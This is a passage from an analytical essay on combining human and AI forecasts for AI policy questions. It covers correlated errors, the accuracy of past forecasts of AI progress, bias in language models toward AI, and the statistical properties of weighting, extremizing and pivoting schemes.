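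Human forecasts made before Metaculus reveals the crowd forecast would be especially useful, because people can't yet copy the crowd. If the spread of these forecasts fell over several years on comparable questions, a common outside source would be a more likely cause than copying. That source could be AI, but it could also be better news coverage or easier access to data, so a study would have to separate AI's influence from these other causes.

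New model releases offer a way to test whether chatbots influence human forecasters. Suppose a company replaces the model in a popular chatbot, and the chatbot's estimate that a ceasefire will last falls from 60% to 45% on a day without relevant news. If human forecasts fall soon afterwards, and this pattern repeats across many questions and releases, the chatbot probably influenced them. Researchers could then use the outcomes to check whether following the chatbot made the crowd more accurate.

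Some of the data for this also exist already, because Metaculus's own bots share a prompt that has stayed largely unchanged since 2024. When an older and a newer model use the same search tool, the difference between their forecasts on a question estimates how the newer model's release would have changed a chatbot's answer. For questions that were open at the time of the release, researchers could compare that difference with how individual people changed their forecasts afterward.

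## Whether the findings carry over to AI policy questions

Almost all the evidence on mixed crowds comes from questions about elections, wars, prices and other events that resolve within months. No published study seems to have measured how adding bots to a human crowd changes its error correlation or its accuracy on questions about AI. Spiro points out that research on AI forecasting in general has concentrated on accuracy and not on the correlation between models' errors. Any answer therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how accurate people and AI forecasters have been separately.

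AI policy questions concern regulation, incidents, company conduct, capabilities and the effects of policies. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked bots whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May (it was) and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes survey questions about technology companies' valuations and hiring. A question on regulation might be whether Congress will require a licence to train the largest models by 2028, and one on incidents might be whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion of damage by 2030. Policymakers often care most about the link between regulation and incidents, such as how likely the attack would be if Congress required licences.

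### How AI policy questions differ from tournament questions

Tournament questions resolve quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions, with an average of 38 days between forecast and outcome. A licensing law could take years to pass and longer to have any effect. Skill at short-range forecasting may not transfer to questions with such long horizons, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) describes even excellent forecasters as an "imperfect fit for long-term questions".

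The outcomes also depend on one another. A single strong model can raise benchmark scores, company revenue and risk ratings at once, so a forecaster who misjudges the pace of progress will get many questions wrong. If the errors on 40 questions have an average correlation of 0.1, applying the formula for the effective number of forecasters to questions shows that the 40 are equivalent to about eight independent ones. Metaculus adjusts the weights of some questions in its bot tournament for this reason.

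AI policy questions also have few precedents. De Neufville says AI's main advantage over people is that it can do a week's research in half an hour, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis. That advantage helps less when there is little history to research. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists questions that nobody can answer by extending a trend line, including whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI and whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

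Finally, language models learn from the same public debate that human experts read. If that debate makes both groups' probabilities 10 points too low, every weighted average of the two will be 10 points too low.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year in a survey by AI Digest. Most were early in their careers in AI and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

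| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
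| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group did well on most of the benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. It also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of each of three risks from its models, giving probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30%. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

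Three questions are too few to prove much, but Nardo sees a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions mostly held up, while those about propaganda, censorship and a divided internet mostly didn't. Since AI policy questions usually depend on politics as well as technology, a good record on benchmarks is only weak evidence of skill at answering them.

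Other groups did worse even on capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts covering 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most members of the same forecasting panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had correctly forecast the 40%, even though they answered months earlier. On this question, who was asked mattered more than their general forecasting record.

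The many underestimates may largely reflect one mistake. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected a return to the slower trend would have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, coding and revenue. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem.

Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later put the figure nearer 75%. Averaging such forecasts with slower ones would have cancelled some of the error on capabilities. It would have helped less on revenue, which even *AI 2027* underestimated. Todd notes that the scenario projected revenue of $38 billion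 a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### What the expert panel expects

The panel Todd joined is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

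For one question, experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the groups' median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. Any weighted average of the three medians lies between 3 and 3.5 hours, so combining the groups could not correct a large underestimate, and neither could adding any number of bots that gave similar answers.

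The panel's best-known forecast is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so summarizing their forecast as "AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence.

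The similarity of the two dates doesn't show that either is right. Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer on how much AI will affect society by 2040. On a 1-to-10 scale of technologies' impact, the gap between their average forecasts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels in nine months because superforecasters raised theirs more than experts did. Both groups saw the same AI progress during that time, and they may have learned the same lesson from it or overreacted in the same way. The outcome won't be known until 2040.

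### How accurate AI forecasters are on AI-related questions

Metaculus's spring tournament is too small to show whether the findings carry over to AI policy questions. AI was one of 17 categories, and the published analysis breaks down the results by question type, not by topic. If the 99 questions that both bots and professionals answered were evenly divided among the categories, about six would concern AI. Given the question-to-question variation estimated earlier, the difference between the two teams on those six would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 19 points, which is as large as the bot team's total improvement since the second quarter of 2025.

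Lu breaks down 12 models' scores by topic, and the category closest to AI is science and technology. Every model did worse there than on politics, and the average Brier score was 0.224 on science and technology and 0.175 on politics. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.149 and 0.120 respectively. The breakdown covers only models, so the science questions may have been harder for humans too. Models also tend to make similar errors, so the same pattern in all 12 is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be.

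*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on scientific advances in general, with questions about 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the correct technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But it was right on only 49% of yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, compared with 57% for always answering no. Some of these questions describe altered versions of real findings, such as a drug that has the reported effect on a receptor but not on pain. Telling real findings from altered ones before publication requires knowledge of a single experiment, and few policy questions require knowledge that specific.

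The models' predicted dates were also too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for GPT-4o. But the collection includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, which would make almost any forecaster's dates look too late. Suppose many possible advances are each equally likely to arrive in 2025, 2027 or 2029, and a model reasonably predicts 2027 for all of them. Only the advances that arrived in 2025 would be in the collection, so every prediction would appear two years late. These figures are therefore weak evidence that models underestimate progress.

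The clearest case of a shared error came in September 2026, when AI solved a Millennium Problem. Top human and AI forecasters had both given this only a 5% chance of happening that year. AI researchers had been even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. Combining human and AI forecasts could not have helped much here, though this is only one event.

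Bots may also share errors about AI because of their instructions. Metaculus's own bots share a prompt that recommends putting extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sensible for a typical tournament, and in spring 2026, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved no. But it could make all these bots too cautious about AI capabilities. Metaculus could test this by running the same bots without that sentence and comparing their scores on AI questions.

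Old training data could have a similar effect. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Search reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. Because AI changes so quickly, bots built on the same model could share outdated assumptions within months. Search can also introduce errors. According to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), news articles improved models' forecasts in some domains and worsened them in others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. Rumours about unreleased models are common in AI news, and many bots may read the same ones.

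### Whether models are biased about AI

There is good evidence that language models overrate AI in some respects. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) had 11 models estimate the salaries of 2,004 American jobs. Half were AI jobs, and the other half matched them in occupation, industry, state and other details. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. The researchers then swapped job titles within matched pairs and left the other details unchanged. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, whereas the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

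To check whether the bias applied to high technology in general rather than AI in particular, Trabelsi and colleagues also asked the models how many degrees and certificates various computing programmes had awarded. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for similar programmes in fields such as networking and cybersecurity. All 11 models were biased in the same direction in both tests, so averaging different models would not remove the bias. But none of them could search, and the tests concerned existing facts that a bot could often look up.

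It isn't clear which way this bias would push a policy forecast. A model that overrates AI's importance might forecast too much investment, regulation or public concern. Spiro's three models did overestimate technology events, but on only 24 questions, and AI forecasters' estimates were too low on the Millennium Problem. An organiser therefore has no good reason to raise or lower every AI-related forecast by a fixed amount. People may also share part of the bias, since the AI Digest respondents expected far more public concern about technology than there was. If so, adding people to a panel of bots would not fully offset it.

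Bots also have to forecast the conduct of the companies that built their underlying models. To test for favouritism, researchers could adapt the title swap by describing a fictional safety incident, changing only the company's name, and asking several developers' models whether a regulator will impose a fine. Some differences between companies would be reasonable, but a model would be suspect if it gave an unusually low probability of a fine only for its own developer.

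### The dispute over long-range and conditional questions

People who expect AI forecasters to handle harder questions can point to their rapid progress on one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers it significant that an AI system outranked superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, because these often require judgment about novel events. De Neufville now thinks such judgment matters less than it seemed, since people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. He also argues that a single probability doesn't help decision makers much, because they need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely. AI can explore many such possibilities more cheaply than human panels can.

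By contrast, Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, argues that people still have a role when data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are then "backward looking by definition". Many participants in the expert panel likewise expected AI to do well with plentiful data but to struggle with geopolitical judgment. Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench's longer-range questions have not yet resolved.

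The point about unresolved questions is stronger, because AI forecasters have so far succeeded almost entirely on short-range questions. Hatch's argument also applies to people. Superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress, apparently because they gave too much weight to the slower trend of earlier years. Sparse data make forecasting harder for everyone, and nobody has shown that, on AI questions, bots' forecasts suffer more than people's.

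Some direct evidence suggests that people are better than AI at conditional questions. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasters significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts he interviewed expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test, with results due in a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, so organisers may be tempted to rely on them before the results are out.

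Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose the underlying danger from AI-enabled cyberattacks is equally likely to be high or low, and a licensing law reduces the chance of a major attack in both cases.

| Underlying danger | Chance that the law passes | Chance of an attack with the law | Chance of an attack without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 20% | 5% | 10% |

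If the law passes, the danger is probably high, and the overall chance of an attack is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If the law does not pass, the danger is probably low, and the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. The law therefore seems to make attacks more likely, even though it lowers the chance from 40% to 30% when the danger is high and from 10% to 5% when it is low. People and bots who all answered the conditional question correctly would give these misleading figures, and averaging their answers would not change them.

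Forecasting each row separately solves the problem in this example. Real policies involve many such factors, though, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Alexander suggests that AI could forecast them all for little extra money, whereas asking people to do so would be absurd. But bots that misjudge one factor in the same way would repeat that error in every combination. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what happens. This provides the missing comparison between outcomes with and without the change, though success at forecasting a game may not carry over to legislation.

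### How long a track record would take

To estimate how much weight AI forecasts deserve on AI policy questions, an organiser needs resolved questions that both people and bots have answered. When Alur and colleagues combined their AI system's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions, the published interval for the AI weight was 0.35 wide. With 40 comparable questions, it would be √(1,610/40) ≈ 6.3 times as wide, or about 2.2. The weight must lie between 0 and 1, so that interval would include every possible value.

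If that interval already allows for repeated forecasts of the same market, it is fairer to compare 40 questions with the 322 markets in the test. The width would then be about 1.0, still far too wide to be useful. Correlated outcomes would widen the interval further in either case.

The data will accumulate slowly. If Metaculus runs three tournaments a year like the one in spring 2026, and a seventeenth of the questions shared by professionals and bots concern AI, there will be about 17 new AI questions a year. Collecting 40 would take more than two years and collecting 1,610 about 90 years, while the bots would change every few months. Conditional questions would take even longer, because a forecast of what happens if a law passes can be scored only if the law passes. If one in five such laws passes, scoring 40 forecasts would take 200 questions.

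Well-chosen short-term questions could help build a track record sooner. From 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to develop "conditional trees", which link long-term risks from advanced AI to earlier events that would make them more or less likely. An organiser could score people and bots on those events sooner than on the long-term risks. But a forecaster could predict the early events well and still misjudge what they imply for the long-term risk. For several years, any organiser who combines human and AI forecasts on AI policy will therefore have to use weights based on other subjects or choose them without a track record.

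## Weighting schemes that limit the effect of correlated AI forecasts

Some weighting schemes need no resolved questions, so an organiser can use them to stop bots from dominating a panel even when the forecasters have no track record. Others weight forecasters by their past results, and can do worse than a plain average when those results are few. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) found no consensus on the best method for combining human experts' forecasts.

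In the worked example of a mixed panel, the average of the 50 people has an error variance of 0.216, the average of the 50 bots has one of 0.482, and the covariance between the two errors is 0.1. The combined forecast has its lowest error variance, 0.189, when the bots' average gets 23% of the weight.

### Headcount weighting and the median

Headcount weighting needs no data, but the AI share of the total weight depends on how many bots are entered. In the example, the error variance is 0.225 with 50 bots and 0.348 with 200, both higher than for the people alone. Someone who enters the same bot ten times gets ten times the influence.

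The median gives no protection against a majority of bots, and can be even closer to their forecasts than the mean is. Suppose 20 people forecast near 30% and 30 bots range evenly from 55% to 65%. The median is then about 57%, within the bots' range, while the mean is 48%. With 30 people and 20 bots, the median would be near 30%, and the bots would have almost no effect on it.

Trimming the extremes has a similar problem. Discarding the ten lowest and ten highest forecasts would remove ten people and ten bots and raise the bots' share from 60% to 67%.

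The choice between a mean and a median matters much less within a single group. When Alur and colleagues combined ten runs of their system, the mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and a trimmed mean 0.1142. An organiser can therefore take the median within each group, to guard against an occasional absurd forecast, and then take a weighted mean of the two medians.

### A fixed share for AI

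To use group weighting with a fixed AI share, the organiser only needs to know which forecasts came from bots. The table shows the error variance of the hybrid aggregate for different shares. In the second column of results, human and AI errors are more alike, with a covariance of 0.2 instead of 0.1. In the third, the covariance is 0.1 but there are only five people.

| AI share | 50 people, covariance 0.1 | 50 people, covariance 0.2 | Five people, covariance 0.1 |
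|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.360 |
| 10% | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.314 |
| 20% | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.282 |
| 33% | 0.194 | 0.238 | 0.258 |
| 40% | 0.203 | 0.251 | 0.255 |
| 50% | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.261 |

The organiser doesn't need to know the best share precisely. In the original example, shares of 10% and 40% both beat the people alone, although 10% is less than half the best share and 40% is almost twice it. The number of bots hardly matters beyond the first 50, because adding more barely changes the error of their average.

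Giving the bots a fixed share of the weight also limits how far they can move the forecast. If people average 30% and bots 60%, a 20% share for the bots moves the result by six points. In the *ForecastGym* test, where the models' forecasts added no information to the market price, a 20% share worsened the Brier score by only 0.003.

The main risk is that human and AI errors are more alike than the organiser assumes. If their covariance is 0.2, giving the AI forecasts 10% of the weight leaves the error variance unchanged, but giving them 40% raises it by 16%.

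Small panels should give AI more weight than large ones. In the example, the best AI share is 40% with five people and 23% with 50, but it never falls below about 21%, because adding people can't remove the error people have in common. Benjamin and colleagues initially set the weight of a machine forecast relative to the whole crowd, then switched to counting it as several average people, so that its share fell as the crowd grew.

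A fixed AI share can also become outdated as bots improve. If the human and AI averages are equally accurate, the best AI share is 50%, but a share of a third achieves 89% of the possible gain and a share of a fifth achieves 64%. When there are no relevant results to go on, a share between a fifth and a third is a sensible default. The lower end suits panels whose members consult the same models the bots use.

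### Averaging within model families first

A fixed AI share doesn't stop one popular model from dominating the AI average. To prevent that, an organiser can average the repeated runs of each bot, then the bots in each model family, and finally the families. Entering more copies of a bot then adds no weight to its family. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) supports this treatment of copies, since its model gives each of N completely redundant experts one Nth of the weight a single expert would get alone.

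The organiser has to know which model each bot uses and decide what counts as a family. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts versions of GPT-5 with different prompts in one family but GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini in separate ones. This grouping reduced 313 entries on ForecastBench to 91 families. An organiser worried about shared errors might prefer broader families, such as all models from one developer.

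Giving each model family equal weight helps more when errors are much less correlated between families than within them. Suppose 40 of 50 bots use one family, two other families have five bots each, and every bot has an error variance of 0.6. If the error correlation is 0.85 within families and 0.80 between them, weighting the families equally instead of the bots lowers the error variance of the AI average only from 0.502 to 0.494. If the correlations are 0.95 and 0.60, it falls from 0.499 to 0.431.

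The first case may be closer to reality. Kohli found that the average error correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than between them, though on a language task rather than forecasting. Aitchison and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from different companies, were largely interchangeable in their best team. Averaging by family therefore helps protect against duplicate entries, but it can't remove errors that models from different companies share. It also gives a weak family as much weight as a strong one unless the organiser excludes bots that are clearly worse.

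### Weights based on track records

Giving more weight to forecasters with better records can work well for people. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) describes a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions whose outcomes only the organiser knows. In earlier comparisons, this method generally did better than equal weights or the best expert. The paper also relays a warning that such weighting can rely too heavily on a few people.

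In a mixed panel, giving more weight to accurate forecasters can worsen the problem of correlated bots. If errors were independent, the best rule would be to weight each forecaster by the inverse of their error variance. Under that rule, each person in the example gets a weight of 1 and each bot 1/0.6 = 1.67. Fifty bots then have 62.5% of the total weight, and the panel's error variance is 0.266, compared with 0.225 when all forecasters are weighted equally. With 200 bots, the bots have 87% of the weight and the error variance is 0.390.

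The same rule works much better on the two group averages, because each group's error variance then reflects how much its members' errors cancel out. The error variance is 0.216 for the human average and 0.482 for the AI average, so weighting by inverse variance gives AI a 31% share and the panel an error variance of 0.192.

Real Brier scores also include luck in how events turned out, which makes the groups look more equal than they are. If luck adds 1 to both variances, they become 1.216 and 1.482, and the rule gives AI 45% of the weight. The error variance is then 0.213, only slightly lower than without the bots.

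Track records are more useful for choosing bots than for setting their combined weight. FutureEval's large teams performed badly because they included many weak bots, and a modest track record is enough to exclude the worst ones.

### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen's method weights forecasters by how much they improve the crowd's forecast rather than by their individual accuracy. For each resolved question a person answered, the organiser scores the crowd's mean forecast with and without that person. The person's contribution is the average difference between the two scores across those questions. The organiser drops everyone whose contribution is not positive and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

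On their scale, the crowd's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 minus 100 times the squared error of its mean forecast. Suppose an event happens and the crowd's mean is 60% with Ann and 58% without her. The scores are 84.0 and 82.4, so her contribution is 1.6 points. Someone who is right when most others are wrong contributes more than someone who is right along with everyone else. Ordinary track records are a poor way to tell members of a correlated crowd apart, because nearly everyone does well or badly on the same questions.

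Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 volunteers' forecasts of current events and on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters over 53 quarters. It outperformed equal weights and weights based on absolute accuracy in the first study, and the second replicated the finding. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a multiyear geopolitical tournament. The method needs a moderate amount of data. The simulations in Chen's slides, *Contribution weighted model*, used 40 practice questions and 15 contributors.

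These were all human crowds, and a large bloc of similar bots could make the method work poorly. In the example with 50 people and 50 bots, removing one bot lowers the error variance from 0.2246 to 0.2233, so every bot has a negative contribution. The organiser would drop all 50 and return to the people's 0.216, although keeping the bots and giving them less weight would have helped. The organiser can avoid this by dropping one forecaster at a time and recalculating the contributions. In the example, this would leave 15 bots, because each bot's contribution becomes positive once only 15 remain. With real data, chance would affect which ones remained.

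The table compares the schemes in the example, assuming the organiser knows the true variances. It therefore excludes the error from estimating weights.

| Scheme | Error variance, 50 bots | Error variance, 200 bots |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Headcount weighting | 0.225 | 0.348 |
| Individual track records | 0.266 | 0.390 |
| Contributions, dropping everyone negative at once | 0.216 | 0.216 |
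| Track records of the two group averages | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Fixed AI share of 20% | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Best AI share, 23% | 0.189 | 0.189 |

### Covariance weights and the equal-weights puzzle

Bates and Granger's method sets the weights to minimise the error variance of the combined forecast, which produced the 23% in the example. To weight two group averages, the organiser has to estimate two variances and one covariance, but weighting all 100 forecasters separately would require 100 variances and 4,950 covariances.

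Separate weights are especially unstable when bots are similar. Suppose two bots have error variances of 0.5 and 0.6 and an error correlation of 0.95. The formula gives the better bot a weight of 134% and the other −34%. If the estimated variances were reversed, the weights would swap, even though the bots are nearly identical.

Economists have long observed that simple averages of forecasts often do better than weighted averages whose weights were estimated to be optimal. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). Estimation error explains much of the puzzle. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, when two forecasts are combined, uncertainty in the weight on one of them increases the variance of the result by the variance of that weight times the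 variance of the difference between the forecasts.

In the example, that difference has a variance of about 0.5. If luck again adds 1 to every squared error, a share estimated from n independent questions has a variance of roughly 2.4/n. Estimating the share therefore adds about 1.2/n to the panel's error variance. The next table shows how many questions an organiser needs for an estimated AI share to do better, on average, than each alternative.

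| Alternative | Its error variance | Questions needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount weighting with 200 bots | 0.348 | 8 |
| Equal weights for the two groups | 0.225 | 35 |
| People only | 0.216 | 45 |
| Fixed AI share of 40% | 0.203 | 85 |
| Fixed AI share of 10% | 0.198 | 135 |
| Fixed AI share of 20% | 0.190 | 2,200 |

Even a poorly chosen fixed share would beat an estimated one until the organiser had about 100 resolved questions. In practice the organiser would probably need more, because outcomes are often related and bots change. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* describes changes in the underlying process as a likely cause of unstable weights, and one such change is a company replacing the model behind a bot.

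The forecast combination puzzle is not a good argument for headcount weighting, though. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises Smith and Wallis's explanation that a simple average can perform best when the best weights are close to equal. They are far from equal with 200 bots, where headcount weighting gives AI 80% of the weight but the best share is 23%. The puzzle instead supports weights that depend little on past data, such as a fixed share for each group.

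Some studies may also have missed real gains from better weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variation in the underlying forecasts can easily hide a large effect of the weights. A test that finds no significant improvement is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

### Shrinking estimates towards a default

An organiser with some resolved questions can combine an estimated share with a default one. If the estimate has variance v, and the best share typically differs from the default by an amount d, the estimate should get a weight of:

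d² / (d² + v)

Suppose the default AI share is 20% and the organiser thinks the best share is typically about 15 points away from it. Under the previous approximation, an estimate from 40 questions has a standard error of about 24 points, so it should get 27% of the weight. If the estimated share is 60%, the organiser would set the AI share at 31%. If the same estimate came from 400 questions, it would get 79% of the weight and the organiser would set the share at 52%.

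Another approach simplifies the correlations instead of the weights. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes estimating each expert's skill but assuming the same correlation between every pair of experts. This did better than alternative methods on economic and experimental forecasts with little historical data.

A single correlation poorly describes a panel with two very different groups. In the example, the error correlation is 0.2 between people, 0.8 between bots and about 0.13 between a person and a bot. The average over all pairs is 0.31, and using that figure for every pair would give every person a negative weight. An organiser could use a separate correlation for each of the three kinds of pair, or apply the method only within the AI group.

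### Learned aggregators

A learned aggregator fits a formula to past forecasts and outcomes. The best recent evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who used forecasts that 70 language models had made on ForecastBench. They divided the models into 16 overlapping groups, with the models in each group having answered the same questions. They then formed 1,121 pairs in which both models were less accurate than the best one in their group. For each pair, they fitted two non-negative coefficients using about half the questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest.

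The fitted pair matched or beat the group's best model in 28% of cases, while the pair's plain mean did so in 6%. The fitted pair did at least as well as both of its members in 96% of cases, compared with 66% for the mean. Adding models helped little. At least one fitted pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 for teams of three and 11 for teams of four or five.

This looks like an exception to the equal-weights puzzle, but the researchers had at least 500 training questions to estimate two coefficients. Their test was also easier than an organiser's task, which is to apply old coefficients to new questions. They split the questions at random, so the training and test sets covered the same period and could contain parts of the same compound question.

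The coefficients also didn't have to add up to one, so the formula could both choose weights and correct a tendency to forecast too high. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating individual models doesn't generally explain the gains. However, learning the coefficients worked especially well in finance, where the best models scored between 0.210 and 0.247, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Some of the improvement may come from making poor forecasts less extreme.

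Formulas learned from small datasets are less reliable. Douven's logistic regression had a better average score than the plain mean, but it was closer to the outcome on only 46 of the 94 test questions, so its advantage came from larger gains on fewer questions. A model update could also easily make its negative weights wrong.

*Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that, in its general model, the number of past questions needed to learn a good aggregator grows exponentially with the number of experts. It lists earlier studies with only 24 to 100 questions. Weighted averages need less data because they are much simpler than the best possible aggregator, but an organiser would still be wise to learn weights only for the human average and one or two AI averages.

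### When extremizing is justified

Even with good weights, averaging can produce a forecast that is too cautious. Extremizing corrects this by raising the odds to a power. With an exponent of 2, a forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 84% (odds of 49 to 9). As in the earlier example of two forecasters at 70%, the higher figure is right only if the forecasters hold different information.

The exponent should therefore depend on how much information the forecasters share. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* adds the log-odds of independent experts and averages those of completely redundant ones. For equally good experts who are partly redundant, the exponent is the effective number of forecasters. If 50 bots all forecast 70%, and the errors in their evidence have a correlation of 0.8, the exponent is 1.24 and the result is 74%. Treating the bots as independent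 would give almost 100%.

Too much extremizing lowers a forecast's score. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 84% loses 6.6 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, about five times the gap between the professional and bot teams in spring 2026. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, found a similar risk when combining people's estimates. On 85 people's answers to 180 questions, models that assumed independence were overconfident and did worse than a model that allowed for correlation.

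Extremizing isn't always justified, even when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two people each see ten different tosses of a biased coin, and each sees seven heads. Both estimate a 70% chance of heads on the next toss, and so would someone who had seen all 20. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue for combining the evidence behind probabilities, because the same probability can reflect very different evidence.

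Language models tend to hedge, which is another reason to extremize their forecasts. Alur and colleagues corrected their system's forecasts with an exponent of √3, or about 1.73. An exponent fitted to a different set of questions did worse, with a Brier score of 0.1104 instead of 0.1076. Extremizing also improved superforecasters' forecasts, with a best exponent of 1.72.

A bot's builder may already have extremized its forecasts by raising the odds to the power √3. If the organiser does the same again, the total exponent is 3, and an original forecast of 70% becomes 93%. Benjamin and colleagues also found in retrospect that their best method for combining human forecasts extremized less than the others, particularly early in the season. The safest default for a mixed panel is not to extremize until a test on resolved questions shows that it helps.

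### Pivoting away from shared information

Pivoting, a method that Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed for human crowds, corrects for shared information without using past results. Each forecaster gives a forecast and also predicts the average forecast of the others. The organiser then moves the crowd's average forecast away from the average of those predictions.

Suppose everyone has read a public report that suggests 40%, and each person also has noisy private evidence that averages 60%, the correct figure. Each person weights the two equally, so the crowd averages 50%. The report gets half the weight in the crowd's forecast, although a single source deserves very little weight beside so many private ones.

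When people predict the others' average, they know that the others have also read the report, but they don't know the others' private evidence. Their best guess for that evidence is their own forecast, which averages 50%, so their predictions average 45%, halfway between 40% and 50%. The simplest form of pivoting adds the five-point difference to the crowd's average, which gives 55% and corrects half of the error. Correcting all of it would require knowing how much weight people gave the report.

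Pivoting could help if panel members consult the same chatbot and know that the others do too. They would expect the others to lean towards its answer, so pivoting would move the average away from it. If they don't realise how many others use the chatbot, the correction will be too small. Pivoting also cannot remove a bias that nobody recognises as shared.

Pivoting can do little to change the average forecast from copies of one bot. If they all forecast 60% and correctly predict that the others will too, the difference between their forecasts and their predictions is zero, so the average stays the same. No published test seems to cover mixed crowds of people and bots, so a pivoted forecast is safer to report as an experiment than to rely on.

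### Protections in the procedure

Weights work only if the organiser can separate human forecasts from AI forecasts. The most useful protection is to record each person's forecast before showing them any AI output. The organiser can then use the original forecasts if the AI output turns out to be harmful.

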